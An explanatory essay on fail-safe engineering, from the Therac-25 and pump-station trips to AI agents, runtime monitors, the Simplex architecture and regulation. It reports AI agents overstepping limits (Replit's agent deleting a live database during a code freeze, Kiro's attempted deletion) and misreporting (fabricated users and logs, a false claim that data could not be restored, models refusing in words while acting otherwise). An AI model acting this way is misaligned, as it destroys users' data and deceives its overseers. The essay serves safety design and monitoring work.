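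In February 1987, American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. By then, AECL had announced a hardware turntable interlock and a circuit that would shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software did. Leveson and Turner conclude that designers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

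### Was cost the reason?

Leveson and Turner remark that companies generally were starting to decide that hardware interlocks were "not worth the expense", or were putting more faith in software. They cite no AECL document that gives cost as the reason the Therac-25 lacked these interlocks, and they could not get detailed information about how AECL developed the software. Leveson's later account, *Medical Devices*, says that no one ever officially investigated the accidents. The Therac-25's new type of accelerator was cheaper to produce, but that does not explain the missing interlocks.

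The two explanations are also hard to separate. If AECL believed that the computer would almost never choose the wrong mode, an interlock would have seemed a waste of money at almost any price. AECL's refusal to add an independent turntable check after the Hamilton accident is harder to excuse, but the record does not show what the check would have cost or why AECL refused.

There is better evidence that customers' wishes affected the design. Operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, so before delivering the first machine, AECL let them copy existing data by pressing the return key. This made the fast editing at Tyler possible. The request was reasonable, since operators had patients waiting and couldn't have known that the software would not keep up.

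### The cost of false trips

The Therac-25 stopped so often for harmless reasons that operators learned to carry on. One clinic averaged 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. At Hamilton, the machine stopped five times during one treatment, showing "no dose" each time, and the operator kept pressing the key to proceed, as was normal practice. Canada's regulator wanted such faults to require a full reset, but AECL only reduced the permitted retries from five to three.

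Fail-safe design deliberately accepts some false trips. If a pump station shuts down whenever a sensor wire breaks, a dangerous fault causes only a lost morning of pumping. But the owner pays for every lost morning and may never see the accident that a trip prevents, so there will be pressure to make the trip less sensitive.

Suppose the pressure can rise by half a bar per second and the trip takes two seconds to stop the pumps. If the trip is set at 8.5 bar, the pressure peaks at 9.5 bar. Raising the setting to 9.5 bar means the pressure can reach 10.5 bar unless the relief valve opens, which is above the limit of even a sound vessel.

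Bypassing the trip is worse. Ordinary faults already disable it for the permitted 2 percent of the time, and switching it off for one week a year adds another 1.9 percent, which nearly doubles the risk. HSE expects companies to control who may override a protection, and to record and review each override. These controls are useful, but they don't reduce the false trips that make people want to override the trip.

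### Two out of three

Voting among sensors reduces false trips. With three sensors, the station can require at least two to show high pressure before it stops the pumps. A single faulty sensor then cannot stop the pumps on its own, and the other two can still stop them if one sensor dies.

In the table, each sensor is assumed to miss 1 percent of real demands and to give a false high reading once every two years, with a technician repairing the sensor within a day. One in ten failures of either kind has a cause that affects all the sensors.

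| Arrangement | Fails to act when needed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | One every 2 years |
| Two sensors, either can stop the pumps | 1 in 900 | About one a year |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 1 in 50 | One every 20 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | 1 in 800 | One every 19 years |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree before the pumps stop is almost as safe as letting either of two sensors stop them, and it causes far fewer false trips. An owner who cares mainly about output might prefer two sensors that must agree, which is cheaper and stops the station just as rarely. A specification that requires only "two sensors" would allow this arrangement, even though it is about twice as likely as a single sensor to fail to stop the pumps when needed.

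The water company has to buy, wire and test two more sensors than with a single-sensor design. If a false trip costs £3,000, voting saves about £1,300 a year, so it pays for itself if the extra sensors cost less than that per year to own and test. A refinery that loses £500,000 each time it stops would save over £200,000 a year. Voting is therefore one of the easier safety measures to sell to a client, because much of the benefit is money the client saves.

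The specification also has to cover what happens while one sensor is away for repair. If both remaining sensors must agree before the pumps stop, the station is less safe until the third returns, but if either one can stop the pumps, false trips become more common. The system should report any sensor that disagrees with the others, because a broken one may otherwise go unnoticed until a second one fails.

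Voting covers only the sensors. If all three send their signals to one switch that sticks on 1 percent of demands, the whole trip will fail about 1.1 percent of the time. If the three sensors share one small pipe, a blockage can also make them all miss a rise in pressure. Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, a look back at the accidents after 30 years, warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, in which case one software error may disable both the software protection and the hardware backup.

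## Fail-safe design in AI deployments

The pump station's trip only compares a pressure with a set limit, but a safeguard on an AI system may have to judge whether a command will delete the wrong file, or whether a driverless car should wait at a junction. Often no single reading is enough to decide. Designers can still plan for the AI going wrong by defining a safe state, limiting what the AI can do, monitoring it, arranging for a simpler system or a person to take over, and deciding how to recover.

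Suppose the water company buys two AI systems. One adjusts pump speeds to save electricity. The other updates customers' accounts and is an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools.

| Step | AI that controls the pumps | AI agent that updates accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Define the safe state | Pumps and compressor off | Every account either fully updated or unchanged |
| Limit permissions | Can set the speed within a fixed range; cannot alter the trip | Can edit tariffs; cannot delete accounts or backups |
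| Monitor | Pressure, flow and valve positions | Each command before it runs |
| Hand over | To a simple controller that holds 7 bar | To a clerk who approves or rejects the change |
| Recover | An engineer finds the cause before restarting the AI | Staff undo unfinished changes and check the accounts |

Permission limits deserve the most attention because they work even when the monitor misses a mistake. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes listing every tool an agent can reach, and the harm it could do with each, before setting any limits. In the paper's example, a hospital's diagnostic agent can read patients' records but cannot alter them, and a clinician must approve any change of treatment. Narrow permissions take time to set up and to revise whenever the agent's job changes, so a team that is short of money will be tempted to give the agent an administrator's password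 instead.

### The permissions behind the Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. It deleted the application's live database even though he had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing.

The freeze was only an instruction. The agent could still write to the live database because Replit did not yet automatically separate live data from the copy that developers experiment on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began introducing that separation. This was the right fix, because an agent without access to the live data cannot delete it, even if it misreads an instruction.

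*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case. It says that the agent also created 4,000 fake users, with false logs, to hide the deletion. The agent's purpose is harder to establish than the deletion, so that part of the account deserves some caution. But the agent's messages were clearly a poor guide to the state of the database. Lemkin reported that the agent told him he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

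Ng and colleagues want the software around an AI model to accept a task as finished only if it can check the result without relying on the model's own report, for example by comparing the database with an earlier copy. They examined 12 agent systems and found documentation of anything similar for only two.

According to press reports, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let a coding agent called Kiro try to "delete and recreate" part of a system before a 13-hour disruption. Amazon disputed that the AI was at fault and blamed misconfigured access controls. Even if Amazon is right, the access controls were the part of the design that should have limited the damage from the agent's mistakes.

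Strict permissions make an agent less useful, because an agent without access to the live database cannot repair it. One compromise is to grant access for a single task and let it expire afterwards.

### Stopping halfway through a change

Suppose the water company's agent is raising the tariff by 10 percent on 40,000 accounts, and a monitor halts it after 25,000. The halt leaves the other 15,000 accounts on the old tariff. If a clerk restarts the job from the beginning, the first 25,000 get the increase twice and are charged 21 percent more than the old tariff.

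Database *transactions*, an old remedy for this, group changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent makes its changes inside one transaction, halting the agent returns all 40,000 accounts to the old tariff.

A transaction usually covers only one database, though, and the agent may also have told a bank to collect payments. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) recommends that the software record each intended step before carrying it out, and pair it with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment. Each request should also carry a unique code, so that repeating the request has no further effect. With those codes, the clerk could safely restart the tariff job from the beginning.

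Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* counts sending messages, transferring money and deleting data as irreversible actions, and recommends stronger controls for them. A check after such an action can only limit the consequences, so a monitor has to approve the action before the agent takes it.

The specification therefore needs to define what happens when the agent is stopped, as well as requiring that "the operator must be able to stop the agent". For example, it might say, "When the monitor halts the agent, the agent must not start any new changes, and the database must restore every account in the unfinished batch to its previous state within one minute."

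### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes a text message that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, sent to Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 that evening, in which he told her that one of her cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire.

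A driverless taxi that has stopped is unlikely to run anybody over, so stopping seems safe for its passenger and for people crossing the road, but it can endanger somebody in a burning building nearby if the taxi blocks a fire engine.

Waymo designed its cars to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco power cut, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But the cars sometimes sent requests for staff at a remote centre to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind.

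Suppose 300 cars each send one request an hour on a normal day, and each request takes a minute to answer. Twenty staff can easily handle those five requests a minute. If all 300 cars send a request at the same moment, the last car waits 15 minutes in the junction, and it may send another request at the next dark signal.

This was a common-cause failure, in which one power cut disrupted the whole fleet and overloaded the people who were supposed to help. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Software that treats each car as a separate problem would not find that order.

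Waymo did not cause the power cut, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That is plausible, since human drivers also had to cope without signals, but the fire engine needed a clear road regardless of what caused the congestion.

During the evening Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, as Smart Cities Dive reports. Parking at the kerb is a much better safe state than stopping in a junction, although a car needs enough working automation to get there. Waymo also announced a software update that would make its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests for confirmation, but the confirmations were meant to catch a car's mistakes, so Waymo needs good evidence that its cars rarely make mistakes at such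 junctions.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. Both proposals could become testable requirements. For example, a regulator could set a maximum wait for remote help when every car in the fleet requests it within the same five minutes.

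Communication with the city also failed. Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m., but the mayor apparently did not learn of this straight away. At 8:24 Waymo's chief executive wrote to him that her teams had cleared the blocked locations before 7, and apologised that nobody had told him. He then asked whether the cars were completely off the roads, and she confirmed that Waymo had suspended the service.

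Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations. Lurie then asked for statewide standards on how driverless cars should behave in emergencies and at major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### The Simplex architecture

Waymo's cars handed difficult decisions to people, who could not answer fast enough. The *Simplex architecture* instead hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified does the normal work, and a checker switches to the simple one before the system reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover.

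For the pumps, the company can calculate when to switch. As before, the pressure can rise by at most 0.5 bar a second. Suppose the checker reads it every half second and the simple controller needs two seconds to stop the rise. To stay below the sound vessel's 10-bar limit, the checker must switch at or below

10 − 0.5 × (0.5 + 2) = 8.75 bar

The calculation does not depend on how the AI works, because even a badly trained AI cannot make the pressure rise faster than the pumps allow. The company can therefore use an AI that it doesn't understand, as long as the checker, the simple controller and the figure of 0.5 bar are correct.

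A language model that acts as an agent is much harder to protect in this way. No gauge shows how close it is to a harmful action, and it can go from harmless to disastrous in a single command. A wrong output can also look normal. For example, a command that puts a customer on the wrong tariff has the same form as a correct one. There may also be no simple controller to switch to, because no short, verified program can answer a customer's complaint. The fallback is then usually to halt or call a person, both of which can cause problems.

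In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven language models access to files and program code and set them four tasks. One task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the model refused in writing, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. Several models, including GPT-4o, behaved like this. A monitor that read only the written answers would have recorded a refusal.

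In another task, a model correctly calculated an average profit and then repeated the same calculation until it ran out of turns. A checker with simple rules can catch both kinds of behaviour by blocking access to a file once the model has refused the task and stopping the run after three identical commands. Yu and colleagues tried such a checker on recordings of the failures, and it caught them without blocking harmless work. This evidence is weak because they designed the checker after seeing those failures, only one of the four tasks was legitimate, and the models were far from the newest. Still, it suggests that Simplex can work for the parts of an agent's behaviour that a rule can describe.

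A company may use a second language model to check the first. The two may make the same mistakes, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also found that larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the checker from another supplier may help less than a client expects.

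### What a monitor costs to run

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. A monitor that misses 5 percent of the harmful actions lets one through every two days on average. If it also stops 1 percent of the harmless actions, it causes about 100 needless stops a day.

About 1 alarm in 12 is then real. If a clerk spends five minutes on each, the alarms take nine hours a day, which is more than a full-time job for one person. This workload gives the client a reason to loosen the monitor. Suppose a looser setting cuts false alarms to 0.1 percent but misses 20 percent of harmful actions. The table compares this with adding a second monitor, where either monitor can stop the agent.

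| Arrangement | Harmful actions let through | Needless stops a day |
|---|---|---|
| One strict monitor | One every 2 days | About 100 |
| One loosened monitor | 2 a day | About 10 |
| Two strict monitors, independent misses | One every 40 days | Up to 200 |
| Two strict monitors, half their misses have a shared cause | One every 4 days | Up to 200 |

If two monitors miss many of the same harmful actions, adding the second only halves the number that get through and may double the number of needless stops.

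Each day, loosening the monitor saves the clerk about seven and a half hours, worth some £230 at £30 an hour, but lets through 1.5 more harmful actions. This is worthwhile only if a harmful action costs less than about £150 on average. A wrong tariff might cost less than that, but a deleted database would cost far more. The company should loosen the monitor for small, reversible changes and keep it strict for deletions and payments.

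The strict setting also depends on a clerk who stays alert through 100 false alarms. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned US officials that people who see too many approval requests begin to approve them without looking. If the clerk approves one in five of the harmful actions that the monitor flags, about 2.4 harmful actions get through each day, more than with the loosened monitor and a careful clerk.

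### What runtime-monitor experiments have found

A *runtime monitor* checks a system while it runs and can block an action or trigger a fallback. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built one that tries to predict danger. They recorded an agent at work and reduced each moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. They then counted how often one combination of facts followed another. For example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off in 184 cases, and it turned the stove on next in 31 of them, or about 17 percent.

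The monitor uses these counts to calculate the chance that the agent, given its current position, will stay safe. It steps in when that chance falls below a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.9 it acts at 0.86. It can either halt the agent or add a warning to the agent's instructions and let it continue.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

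| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halts below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halts below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halts below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halts below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest halting rule prevented almost all the unsafe runs, but at least 87 percent of runs ended with the task unfinished. For every 100 attempts, the rule prevented 38 unsafe runs and stopped 49 tasks that would otherwise have been completed. Few clients would pay for such an agent, and a client who already had would probably relax the rule.

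The warnings did better, preventing about 27 unsafe runs per 100 and losing 12 completed tasks. But a warning works only if the model acts on it. One run in seven was still unsafe, so a warning cannot replace a hard block where a mistake could kill somebody.

Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor in a simulator on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It gave some warning before every violation in seven scenarios. On a set of safe drives, it raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but it raised them on 75 percent of the drives at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7.

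In their abstract, Wang and colleagues highlight warnings of up to 15.84 seconds with no false alarms, but warning times at that setting varied widely. One warning came 0.34 seconds before a collision, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels less than 5 metres, and another came 0.01 seconds before a red-light violation. Raising the threshold to 0.7 extended these warnings to 24 and 15 seconds, but the monitor then gave false alarms on every safe drive too. The calculation takes about a tenth of a second, and Wang and colleagues suggest running it only about every half second in a car. The delay could use up a short warning entirely.

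Each model of behaviour was built from only 30 recorded runs. According to the paper's own analysis, a formal guarantee would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for the driving model and could need as many as 100,000 for one household agent. The paper acknowledges this gap and presents its results as evidence that the monitor is useful with little data. A guarantee would also hold only if the true-or-false facts included everything that mattered. More recordings would not help if nobody had thought to include whether a child was in the kitchen.

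### Uber's suppressed braking

Uber's driverless-car project shows what can happen when developers put too much weight on avoiding false alarms. On 18 March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path.

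Uber's developers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency. The delay gave the car time to check the danger, or the test driver time to take over. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 18 metres in one second. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

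Uber's self-driving test car relied on its test driver as the fallback, but the driver had been looking at a phone before the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one. The cut made the human fallback less reliable while the design depended heavily on it, much as a pump station's alarm gives less protection after the company cuts the night shift that would respond to it.

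Needless hard braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. Uber could have tested at lower speeds, or on closed roads, until its software produced fewer false alarms. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and left the Volvo's braking system on.

### What the rules require

California requires a driverless car to have a communication link to a remote operator and to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its automation fails. The phrase allows for cases where stopping immediately may not be the safest available option. Under a state law that applies from July 2026, emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct the cars away within two minutes. In December 2025, before the law applied, the mayor of San Francisco had to text a company's chief executive to make such a request.

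The state can also restrict a fleet without shutting it down. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A car that stops in a live freeway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it, so a fallback that works on a city street may be useless on a freeway.

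The European Union's AI Act covers other uses that it classes as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity. The act would apply to the pump station's AI if the station were in the EU and the AI had a safety role. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. This is better than requiring only an off switch, but the provider must still work out what the safe state is. Stopping an AI that controls the pumps may split the pipe if a fitter has shut off the surge vessel.

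Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows providers to achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A provider can therefore argue that its system is resilient enough without a backup, so a client that wants one should write it into the contract.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as water supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. A company that buys an AI controller before the duties apply will have to set its own fallback requirements.

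Official guidance fills part of the gap, but it is voluntary. In December 2025, cyber security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the computer systems that run physical plants. It advises operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, build in fail-safes and avoid relying on language models for those decisions. For the pump station, that means leaving the trip and the relief valve unchanged and letting the AI adjust the pumps only within the limits they protect.

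For AI agents, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and wherever the user has set a boundary. In a case study of the agent software OpenClaw, it also advises running the off switch on a separate system that the agent cannot alter. China's technical committee on cyber security standards calls for "circuit breakers" on highly autonomous systems.

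A separate off switch for an AI agent is usually cheap, but having people approve the agent's actions takes staff time. If 2 percent of its 10,000 daily actions need approval and each takes a clerk two minutes, the company needs almost seven hours of clerk time every day. If nobody has budgeted for that clerk, staff will either approve requests without reading them or let the agent proceed without approval.
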